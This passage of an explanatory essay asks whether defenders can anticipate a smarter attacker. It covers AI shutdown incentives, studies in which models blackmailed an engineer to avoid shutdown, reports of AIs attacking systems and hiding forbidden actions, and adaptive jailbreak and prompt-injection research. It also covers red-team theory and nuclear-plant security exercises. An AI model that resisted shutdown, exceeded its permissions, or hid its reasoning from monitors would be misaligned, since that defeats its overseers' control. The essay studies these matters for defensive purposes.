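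Pope and his critics agree about a hostile AI. They disagree mainly about how often training would produce one, which is partly an empirical question. A developer who accepted Pope's account of training would still need a security mindset when planning for the finished system.

### Whether anyone can build it

Designing an AI that doesn't resist its developers is difficult even in theory. Arbital discusses an AI that fetches coffee and has a shutdown button. The AI has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. If its developers give it the goal of keeping the button in place, it will still prefer that nobody press the button. If they make it want the button pressed whenever people want that, it has a reason to stop people from wanting it. If they make it want to shut down after someone presses the button, it may first build a second AI to get the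 coffee. Arbital calls implementing its principle a major open problem.

Developers of current AI systems mostly try to train good behaviour instead. In 2025, Anthropic tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Models from across the industry sometimes did so. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude behaved this way and what would change it.

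They concluded that the safety training had a gap. Almost all of it had consisted of ordinary chats without software tools, which had been enough for chatbots but not for agents that could act. Nobody had attacked the model or deliberately trained it to blackmail people. When it got new options, its good behaviour didn't extend to them. The omnipotence test is supposed to reveal this kind of failure in advance.

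To fix the problem, the researchers first trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar dilemma and behaved well. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

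A very different set of examples, in which a person faced the dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice, did just as well with one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour than models trained on cases like the test. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have), the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

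In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Neither the documents nor the stories were written to resemble the test.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to design harmlessness in from the start, because teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour carried over to new situations better than training it on close copies of a test. Training on close copies is similar to defending against a list of scenarios, and it was likewise weak in situations the list left out. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

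But the omnipotence test covers every situation, and these experiments measured how often a model misbehaved in a few. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though a name should make almost no difference to an AI's ethics. Kutasov and colleagues write that they can't list and train on every scenario in which Claude might do harm. They also say that their audits can't yet rule out a scenario in which Claude Opus 4.5 would choose to take catastrophic action, even though it scored 0% on the blackmail tests and others like them.

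Later research made the process faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, someone had already described each problem and built a test for it. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that the team did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

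In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at Anthropic often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. This less hopeful account is compatible with the May results, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training can carry over to distant situations, while Lindsey was describing what often happens. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

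Lindsey's team studies what happens inside a model. This matters for the omnipotence test because a harmful search that finds nothing may leave no trace in the model's behaviour. Developers can sometimes catch such a search by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so his team is working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

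In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, considered most current models fairly well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. These views are consistent under the omnipotence test, because a model can behave well with the options it has now while its developers may have no good reason to expect the same when it has more.

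### A harmless adviser with a public audience

An AI could do harm by answering questions, even if it never searched for ways to hurt anyone. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study an AI adviser with unlimited computing power. Its goal is to help a defender against an attacker, but both can read its advice, and whatever one gains the other loses.

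Suppose a guard must watch a building with many doors. A fixed routine would be easy to exploit, so the best plan is to choose doors at random, with particular odds for each. Working out the odds may be too hard for the guard, so the adviser publishes them. Mattsson and colleagues prove that, in almost all games of this kind, someone who knows the defender's best odds can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations, which researchers believe is an easier type of problem than finding either set of odds from scratch. If the attacker can solve such equations and do anything the defender can, an adviser who gives the defender what she needs in every game also gives the attacker what he needs in every game.

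The same difficulty can arise when the adviser has information rather than computing power. In one of the paper's examples, a treasure is in one of two places, and the defender and attacker each choose one to search. If both find it or neither does, each gets half a point. Without advice, each expects half a point on average. If the adviser privately tells the defender where the treasure is, she expects three quarters of a point, but if it announces the location publicly, each player gets half a point.

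The theorem shows that good intentions and unlimited ability are not enough to make public advice fully useful to defenders while denying attackers their best strategy. It doesn't show that the omnipotence test is impossible to pass, because the adviser could avoid helping the attacker by staying silent. In some other games, the adviser can help the defender without helping the attacker by revealing only part of what it knows. It could also encrypt its advice so that only the defender can read it, or find out who is asking. Some developers already screen users by initially giving only approved organisations access to their most advanced models.

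## Can a defender list what a smarter attacker would do?

A developer who can't be sure that an AI is harmless needs barriers, and people mostly build barriers against attacks they have thought of. Supporters of scenario lists accept that a new list will have gaps, but they hope testers will find them one by one before attackers do. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, October 2026) works out when this hope is justified.

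### Testing and repairing until nothing is left

Their simplest model has a fixed set of N possible attacks. In each round, testers look for attacks that work, and the defender repairs the system against whatever they find. The model rests on three assumptions:

- Repairs work. If testers find an attack in one round, the system resists it by the next.
- Repairs last. No later change to the system reopens an old weakness.
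- Testers can find everything. In every round, they have at least probability ε of finding each attack that is still open.

An open attack therefore survives one round with probability at most 1 − ε, and t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one of the N attacks survives can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so:

P(any attack remains after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t

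Suppose there are a million possible attacks, testers have a 0.1% chance of finding each one per round, and the defender wants to be 99% sure that none remains:

1,000,000 × 0.999^t ≤ 0.01

This takes about 18,400 rounds, which is 50 years at one round a day or about two years at one an hour. The number of rounds depends much less on how many attacks there are than on how hard the best-hidden ones are to find. If there were a billion attacks instead of a million, the defender would need only about 6,900 more rounds, but if testers were a thousand times less likely to find each attack, the defender would need a thousand times as many.

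These rounds can also require many repairs. If a million attacks are open and testers have at least a 0.1% chance of finding each, they will find at least 1,000 on average in the first round, and the defender has to repair them all before the next. The assumptions about repairs are also hard to meet. Majumdar and Chavan point out that blocking one malicious prompt may leave its paraphrases working, and that further training can weaken a model's earlier protections.

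Testers will eventually find an attack even if their chance of finding it falls each round, as long as it doesn't fall too fast. Suppose they have a 1/2 chance of finding a certain attack in round 2, a 1/3 chance in round 3, a 1/4 chance in round 4 and so on. The probability that they still haven't found it by the end of round n is 1/n, which approaches zero, so they will find it eventually. If the chances fall faster, to 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that they never find it, however long they continue.

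### An attack space that keeps growing

New features make new attacks possible. An AI system that can read longer documents, for example, is open to attacks that would not have fitted into shorter ones. Majumdar and Chavan extend the model to a set of possible attacks that grows without end, and prove that the defender will still eventually cover each attack, provided testers always have some chance of finding it. But the defender may never have all of them covered at once.

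Suppose the laboratory's staff keep adding features to their email assistant, which makes two new attacks possible each week. Each week the staff also block the oldest attack that still works. They block attack number 500 in week 500 and will eventually block every later one, so they could give a date for any attack someone named. But by week 500, 1,000 attacks have become possible and 500 of them still work, and an attacker needs only one.

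They could stop adding features, which would make the attack space finite again. The bound would then apply if testers had some chance of finding every attack in that space.

### Attacks the defender cannot think of

A smarter attacker undermines that last condition. If there is even one attack the staff can't conceive of, they won't test for it, so ε is zero for that attack. The bound then becomes N × 1^t, which is N however many rounds they complete. A bound of 1 or more on a probability guarantees nothing.

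A program that typed random characters would eventually produce any message, so ε is arguably never quite zero. For a particular message of 100 characters, using only letters and spaces, the chance on each try is about 1 in 10^143. The theorem still holds with an ε that small, but the wait would be far longer than the age of the universe.

A better objection is that attackers reveal their methods by using them. Majumdar and Chavan count reports of real incidents as one way of discovering attacks, though they note that the guarantee doesn't cover the harm from the first incident. The laboratory has only one secret to lose, so learning from the first incident would be too late. A very capable attacker might also copy the file without leaving any sign, and the staff would then learn nothing from the attack.

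Other researchers have tried to prove that gaps are unavoidable. Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no fixed set of guardrails (the rules and filters that control what an AI system may accept or produce) can stop every harmful prompt. He adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

His proof concerns statements of the form "no program of length n or less prints this prompt". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs that short, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose a guardrail could prove it for one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches through all prompts and proofs until it finds such a case, and prints the prompt. For large n, that program is much shorter than n, which contradicts what the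 guardrail proved. So there are truths about forbidden prompts that the guardrail can never prove.

This supports his conclusion less than it first appears to, because the statement that the guardrail can't prove is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything of that kind. For example, a chatbot that refused every prompt would block all the harmful ones, though it would be useless.

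*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026) examines this trade-off for a language model that can produce any finite text. A guard program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. If no algorithm can, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The theorem does not establish how often a guard will make mistakes in practice, and a developer can enforce some policies exactly. For example, a program could easily check that an output does not contain a verbatim copy of the laboratory's file.

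*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that, under its definitions, there are infinitely many dangerous programs, so any finite list of forbidden programs omits at least one. Whitelisting, which Yudkowsky prefers, avoids this problem.

All these results concern a fixed defence, whereas Majumdar and Chavan let the defender keep making updates. Vassilev similarly recommends that defenders keep looking for new harmful prompts and add rules against them, because his proof doesn't show attackers how to construct one.

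### How readers judge an incomplete list

Updating a list is easier if people notice that something is missing. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether they do. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment. College students looked at a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

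Some students saw a tree with three of the six main branches missing. The instructions warned them that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. If the students had noticed the missing branches, they would have moved those failures to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share "other" should have received |
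|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column comes from the estimates of similar people who saw the full tree. Mechanics who saw the full tree gave "other" only 6%, so those with the shortened tree did allow for some of what was missing. They recovered about two fifths of the missing share, compared with about a sixth for students who saw the same shortened tree. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, but the two groups of mechanics had only 29 people in total, and those with the shortened tree still missed most of that share.

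In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree, with some causes of failure left out, also thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start. A director who reads a short list of threats could likewise think the laboratory is safer than it is.

Later experiments had similar results. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, attributed the effect mainly to how easily different causes come to mind. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, but still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches.

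These readers already knew that cars have batteries. They overlooked ordinary causes that they could have named if asked. A defender against a smarter attacker also faces causes that nobody in the room could name, which the experiments did not test. It is hard to see why people would allow for those any better.

### What a missed route adds

The laboratory's staff can add an "other" branch to their own calculation. Suppose they have improved their defences until the listed routes carry a total risk of 0.3% a year, well below the director's threshold of 1%. They also think there is a 10% chance that a route they missed is open to attackers, and that attackers would succeed through it 20% of the time:

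0.3% + (10% × 20%) = 0.3% + 2% = 2.3%

The missed route adds more than six times as much risk as all the listed routes together, and puts the laboratory over its threshold. Even if the staff eliminated the risk from every listed route, the total would be 2%. To get below 1%, they would have to reduce the chance of a missed route from 10% to less than 3.5%, or make such a route much harder to use.

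The 10% and 20% are invented, and real staff would have little evidence for theirs. People also tend to be too sure of such estimates. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it. Still, leaving the second term out of the sum doesn't avoid the problem, because that amounts to estimating it at zero.

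Both figures depend on the attacker's skill, as do the probabilities for the listed routes. If a smarter attacker raised them to 50% and 60%, the missed route would add 30%.

### Official threats revised after attacks

Governments have more information than a laboratory, but they have also updated their threat descriptions after attacks. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added a vehicle full of explosives to the design basis threat for American nuclear power plants after terrorists bombed the World Trade Center with a vehicle and an intruder drove into a nuclear power plant site, both in 1993.

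The commission revised the description again in April 2003, in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The new version had more attackers, a longer list of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. The commission's staff had been reviewing the threat twice a year, so infrequent review did not cause the delay. They based their recommendations on what terrorists had shown they could do, so the description is likely to change after an attack.

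Some of the description's gaps were deliberate, and a more imaginative staff would not have closed them. GAO found that in 2003 the commissioners left out two weapons that their own staff thought terrorists could plausibly use against a plant. The commissioners based that choice on what they considered reasonable to expect from a private security force.

The two revisions are therefore better evidence that officials revise their descriptions in response to events than that they couldn't have thought of the attacks. A smarter attacker could exploit a gap whether the organisation decided to leave a danger out or nobody thought of it. The organisation can reconsider a danger it left out, and probably has a record of that decision, but it has no record of a danger nobody thought of.

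### Defences that had passed their tests

Machine-learning researchers can measure what happens when an attacker uses attacks that are not on the defender's list. They often test a defence for a language model on a fixed collection of known attacks. These include jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make the model break its rules, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page.

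In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change their methods in response. For most of the 12, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and none of the 12 withstood them. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 human participants, who together succeeded in every scenario.

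Nasr and colleagues explain that developers often design defences using examples of known attacks. A good score on similar examples may then show only that the defence recognises those examples. In other fields, a system that handles only familiar cases is still partly useful, but an attacker can choose to send only unfamiliar ones. The defences with near-zero scores on public tests were often among the easiest to break.

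Other researchers have had similar results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study that got past all eight defences it tested, each more than half the time. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) cite a 2020 study that broke 13 defences whose designers had already tried to test them against adaptive attackers. Ma and colleagues then tested ten defences on five models and found that fixed tests often greatly overstated the protection. One filter stopped every fixed attack on one model but let through 28% of the attacks that adapted to it.

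By autumn 2026, the strongest models had become much better at resisting known attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report that attacks from a large public competition now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But when they used groups of cooperating AI agents to find new attacks, the new attacks still succeeded. Every model they tested became significantly less resistant as the attackers became more capable.

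The attacks in this experiment only had to make a model take a harmless action its user hadn't asked for, and the model might have refused a dangerous one. The Gemini models also ran without the extra protections that normally surround them. The results are therefore a poor guide to how much damage real attackers could do. They are better evidence about whether a defender can list a smarter attacker's methods, because the models had learned to resist nearly all the known attacks and a more capable attacker still found others.

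### A superhuman player with a blind spot

Even a very capable AI might not be able to complete the list for defenders. The board game Go is a good test of this, because programs play it far better than people and the rules allow only a limited number of possible moves each turn. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading program, at superhuman settings. The attacker lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by luring it into serious blunders, mostly involving groups of stones that form a ring.

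KataGo's developer then trained the program on examples of the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the retrained program never lost to the original attacker. They then trained the attacker further, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence, and its win rate rose to 92%.

They also tried nine rounds of attack and repair, much like the rounds in Majumdar and Chavan's model. The program learned to beat the earlier attackers nearly every time when it searched a moderate amount before each move. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, won 81% of its games. The repairs did help somewhat, since that attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the program searched eight times as much. Another attacker still won 42% of its games when the program searched far more than that.

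The KataGo games show that a defender can be far better than people at a task and still have weaknesses that people can exploit. Human experts learned to carry out several of the attacks themselves. KataGo was a much stronger player than its attackers, so the games don't show what happens when a smarter attacker meets a weaker defender.

Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the original ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about the research, KataGo's developer confirmed that two attacks that had looked different to another reader were also ring variations. People can see what these attacks have in common and easily teach a novice to avoid them, but KataGo trained on many examples without learning the general pattern.

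### Repairing whole families of attacks

Supporters of lists can reply that nobody needs to name every attack, because one repair may stop a whole family of them. Vassilev's own argument that there are infinitely many harmful prompts provides an example. He adds a harmless request about the weather to the front of a harmful prompt to make a longer harmful prompt, and this step can be repeated forever. A defender who dealt with the original request properly would not need a separate rule for each version.

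Majumdar and Chavan prove a version of their theorem for families of attacks. Suppose a million attacks are open, and testers try one at random each round. If each repair stops only one attack, the defender needs about 14.4 million rounds on average to stop them all. If the attacks fall into 1,000 families of equal size and each repair stops a whole family, the average drops to about 7,500 rounds.

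This also helps the defender against attacks that nobody can think of, because testers need to find only one attack in each family. If the laboratory's staff think of an infected email attachment and respond by opening all attachments on a computer with no connection to the server, they may also block attacks that use a flaw in the attachment software that they could never have found.

The answer depends on whether the repair covers the whole family of attacks. If it covers only those that testers can find, the staff may be worse off than they realise, because the remaining attacks have an ε of zero and the tests will now find nothing. Something like this happened to KataGo, whose repairs worked on the rings it had seen but left others open. Understanding why an attack works helps the defender a great deal, but a smarter attacker may use attacks that the defender doesn't understand even after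 seeing them.

Many attacks also share steps. Whether thieves steal a password, bribe a technician or use some method nobody has heard of, they still have to get a copy of the file out of the laboratory. A defender can put a barrier at that step without knowing how the thieves would reach it. In the calculation for missed routes, the barrier lowers the 20% chance of success but does not change the 10%.

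Some experiments support this. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine ways to protect secrets held by a language model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail used ordinary software to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Ma and colleagues likewise found that some defences which restrict what an AI agent can do still protected against adaptive attacks, while most of the others either failed or made the agent considerably less useful.

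Such restrictions work best when the defender knows exactly what the agent should be doing. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when users gave vague instructions, such as telling the agent to do whatever a document asked. A check on a shared step also misses any attack that avoids that step. For example, software that inspects the laboratory's outgoing messages won't stop a technician from photographing the screen.

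The staff would therefore still need a list, this time of the ways a file can leave the building. They would have a better chance of completing this one, since it depends more on their own rooms and equipment than on what an attacker might think of. But they could easily miss that a computer can send phone signals from its own memory.

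## Can a weaker red team stand in for a stronger attacker?

The laboratory's staff could easily miss a way to get a file out of the building, so they might hire a red team to look for it. If the team gets the file out, the staff learn of a weakness and can usually see what to fix. If the team fails, the staff learn only that these people didn't find a way with the time and access they had, and a smarter attacker still might find one.

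A failed attack is some evidence of safety, but how much depends on the team. Suppose the staff think there is a 50% chance that their defences have a serious weakness, and d is the chance that the team would find it if it exists. If the team finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives:

P(weakness | nothing found) = (1 − d) / (2 − d)

If a team that would find 90% of such weaknesses reports none, the chance drops from 50% to 9%. If the team would find only 10% of them, the same clean report lowers the chance only to 47%, so the staff have learned almost nothing. The value of d also depends on which attacker the staff are worried about. One team might find 90% of the weaknesses a burglar could use, but only 10% of those a far more capable attacker could use.

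The staff can raise d by how they set up the test. The team should be independent, because the technician who designed the server may not be keen to find a way into it. It should know how the defences work, since a real attacker may spend months finding out. It should be free to choose its methods, because a team that is only allowed to send emails will never discover that the back door is unlocked. If the team fails to get in, that is stronger evidence of security when it had more time or better access than a real attacker would have.

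### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has tested American nuclear plants with force-on-force exercises since 1991. A mock adversary team with abilities taken from the design basis threat tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor's core, while the plant's guards try to stop it.

Lyman (2026) recounts in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that by 1998 the NRC had tested security at 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and the guards at 27 of those tested failed to prevent a simulated meltdown. The owners had strengthened security before the tests, so the plants were probably less secure on an ordinary day. Edwin Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC.

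The industry pushed the NRC to end the programme, and the NRC did so that summer. The leader of the test team objected, the dispute reached the press, and the NRC had to reinstate the tests. In 2005 Congress passed a law requiring the NRC to conduct them at least every three years.

Plants now do much better, although Lyman estimates that about 5 to 10% still fail each year. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 exercises in 2025. The guards succeeded in 30 and failed in two. In the other, they saved the reactor but let the attackers "destroy" some of the equipment. From 2018 to 2025, guards failed eight exercises. If the NRC carried out about 18 inspections in each of those years, as it did in 2025, roughly 6% included a failure, near the bottom of Lyman's range.

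Lyman and the NRC agree that security has improved a lot, so better security probably explains most of the fall in failures. But passing an exercise is weak evidence that a particular plant is secure. A plant that would lose three out of ten such attacks would still pass one exercise 70% of the time and two in a row 49% of the time.

Luck or hints may also have helped some plants pass. GAO staff watched three inspections for their 2006 review. At one, they saw a plant employee make gestures during a safety check that may have shown the guards which targets the attackers would go for that evening. At another, guards could see the attackers getting into position. Plants had 8 to 12 weeks' notice of the date, and the attack usually came soon after the agreed period began.

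The exercises also stopped as soon as the guards beat the attackers. If that happened at the outer fence, nobody learned how well the inner defences worked. Officials from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, suggested letting the attackers go on to challenge each layer in turn. The NRC thought this worth considering but would first have needed to work out how.

Bad results were often more useful than good ones. At one plant, some or all of the attackers got into the protected area in all three exercises, and in two they reached their targets. Because the laser equipment was faulty and the referees were poorly trained, it was unclear whether the guards had "shot" the attackers first. The company still spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, including raising its guard posts and demolishing buildings that attackers could hide behind. The plant passed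 its next test.

Passing even a perfectly run exercise shows only that a plant can stop attackers like those in the design basis threat. GAO concluded that a plant's ability to defend itself is essentially limited to attacks similar to that threat.

### Letting the plants run the tests

In early April 2026, the commissioners decided that the NRC will stop running these exercises when the current three-year cycle ends in 2028. Until then, the NRC will conduct one exercise per inspection, according to the memo that records the decision, *Staff Requirements* (2026). After that, it will observe a single exercise that the plant conducts itself.

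The NRC's staff had instead proposed two NRC exercises per inspection in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), because a single exercise may end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. They also wanted to stop observing plant-run exercises, but the commissioners chose those exercises as the future of the programme.

Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, gave the regulator's reasons in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said that plant operators know their sites better than the NRC does, so involving them will make the scenarios more realistic, though the NRC will still pick the target. The NRC will also stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective", which Groom expects will make both sides focus less on winning and more on learning. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing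 Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), the wider changes to security inspections keep the same goals while using about half the resources.

In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compared the new exercises to professional wrestling and said they would create unacceptable conflicts of interest. He also considers the change legally dubious, since the law requires the NRC to conduct the evaluations and to mitigate such conflicts.

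A background paper by NRC staff supports part of this criticism. It describes three protections against conflicts of interest in NRC-run exercises: an independent team of mock attackers, standard laser equipment, and scenarios written by the NRC. None of these applies when the NRC observes a plant's own exercise. Even in NRC-run exercises, the mock attackers are not fully independent, because the Nuclear Energy Institute manages one of the two teams and power companies manage the other, though NRC inspectors and military advisers oversee both. The same paper reports that exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't see in a plant's written plans.

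Groom is right that knowing the site makes for a better test, but only if the testers who know it want the attack to succeed. The NRC already gave independent inspectors that knowledge. They spent a week touring the plant, studying its defence plan and rehearsing attacks on a model of the site before they wrote the scenarios.

His point about labels is stronger. A plant that could get a bad grade has a reason to dispute every scenario, and the staff wrote that plants did. But the annual report to Congress will no longer include formal outcomes, so nobody outside the NRC will be able to calculate a failure rate like the one above.

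The staff also planned two changes that limit which methods the attackers can use. One is an industry-developed scoring system that caps how many of the abilities in the design basis threat a scenario may combine. The other is to stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow openings in a security boundary, and to assess them through other inspections. Unfair simulations are a problem because an attack that succeeds only because of a quirk of the exercise doesn't prove a weakness. But a tactic that is hard to simulate is not necessarily hard to use, and a real attacker who learned which tactics nobody rehearses would have a good reason to choose one.

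### Measuring the gap in ability

Researchers can study larger differences in ability with AI systems than with the people in nuclear exercises, because they can use models of many different strengths on both sides. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) altered 22 language models so that the models would not refuse to act as testers, and chose 29 models as targets. The testers tried to get the targets to answer 50 harmful requests. With more than 600 pairs, the researchers could see how the results varied with the difference in ability, measured by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

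Better models were better testers, and the relationship was close to a straight line. For a given target, success followed an S-shaped curve and fell sharply once the target was more capable than the tester. The researchers express the gap using the logit, a function that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

gap = logit(tester's score) − logit(target's score)

Their median curve across the targets, leaving out four with a poor fit, is:

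logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

They then used this curve to forecast how human testers would do against future models, assuming that a human expert would score 89.8% on the exam. The formula gives these success rates:

| Target's exam score | Human testers | An attacker as capable as the target |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 31% |
| 89.8% | 31% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% | 31% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 31% |

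The last row shows how badly a weaker team can mislead a defender. If human testers try 50 requests on that target, each with an independent 0.7% chance of working, there is about a 70% chance that none works. The developer might conclude that the model is secure, even though an attacker as capable as the model would succeed with about 15 of the 50. Human testers would find less and less as models improved, even if the models were no safer against equally capable attackers.

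The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact figures. Four of Meta's early Llama models resisted attack much better than their exam scores predicted, probably because of unusually heavy safety training. Exam scores are also only a rough measure of skill at attacking. The testers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in social sciences, such as psychology, than with their scores in science and mathematics, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuasion matters. Human testers can also reuse a trick that worked on one request when they try the next, which the study's four automated methods didn't fully capture.

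Other evidence suggests that a target's capability matters less than the work its developer puts into safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). Davies credits improvements in resistance to investment in engineering. Panfilov and colleagues found a much closer fit for their targets (R² = 0.83), but only after leaving out the four heavily guarded models, which best support Davies's explanation. The two results therefore conflict less than they appear to. A developer can make a model harder to attack than its capability alone would predict, but a low success rate by weak testers doesn't show whether the developer has done so.

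### How long experts need

Success rates are also hard to compare across studies, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on AI red teaming, argues. The number of attempts alone can greatly change the result. An attack that works 10% of the time will work at least once in 25 independent attempts about 93% of the time. Panfilov and colleagues allowed up to 25 attempts per request, so their figures would make the targets look much more vulnerable than figures from a study that allowed one.

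AISI also records how long its experts take, which is more informative when they always succeed in the end. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. But for requests about biological misuse, the time they needed rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from 10 minutes to 7 hours according to Davies.

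This is a large improvement, but a pass-or-fail result would have hidden it because both models failed. A time limit could have hidden the newer model's remaining weakness. A team with five hours would easily have defeated the older model's safeguards but might well have found nothing wrong with the newer model's.

The figures date from December 2025 and measure how long experts at one institute took to defeat safeguards, not how long a more capable attacker would need. Davies reports that safeguards against biological misuse took five hours to defeat, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, so the seven-hour figure is a poor guide to the rest of a model's defences.

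### Giving the weaker team an advantage

A common reply is that a weaker team can compensate with extra time, information or access. This works if the advantage substitutes for whatever makes the real attacker stronger.

Extra time can make up for slower thinking, up to a point. If an attacker thinks ten times faster than the testers, the laboratory can give the testers ten days to find what the attacker could find in one. But if the attacker were as fast as Vinge's prisoner, a human team would need thousands of years to match one day of its thinking.

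Giving testers more information can partly make up for less skill at searching. Testers who have the server's design can spend their time looking for flaws instead of working out the design. But people could read PHP's source code and still missed the flaw that an AI model found. The design also doesn't help against an attacker who relies on a fact the design leaves out.

Experiments with AI testers confirm that such advantages matter. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a model trained to attack other models, reports that testers succeeded more often when they had more computing power, and more often still when they could learn from the target's earlier responses instead of making the same number of separate attempts. GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, when both could query the target equally often. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their curve might miss the effect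 of special training, which can make a model a much better attacker than its exam score suggests.

Access is probably the most useful advantage, because it lets the staff skip the part of an attack they can't imagine. They could give the team a working password and a desk inside the building, then test whether it can get the file out from there. The Nuclear Energy Institute's suggestion to let mock attackers challenge each layer would have had a similar effect.

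If the team can't get the file past the final check on outgoing data, the staff still have to ask whether a smarter attacker could. But that question concerns one small mechanism, which they can study closely and perhaps even prove something about, so it is easier to answer than the same question about the whole building.

The staff can check whether a weaker team's advantage is large enough by having the team attack an old system whose weaknesses a stronger team has already found. If the weaker team, with a month and the full design, finds 18 of the 20 known weaknesses, the advantage has made up for most of the difference in skill. But this is evidence only about those two teams, because an attacker stronger than both might know of 200 more weaknesses.

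### Using AI systems as testers

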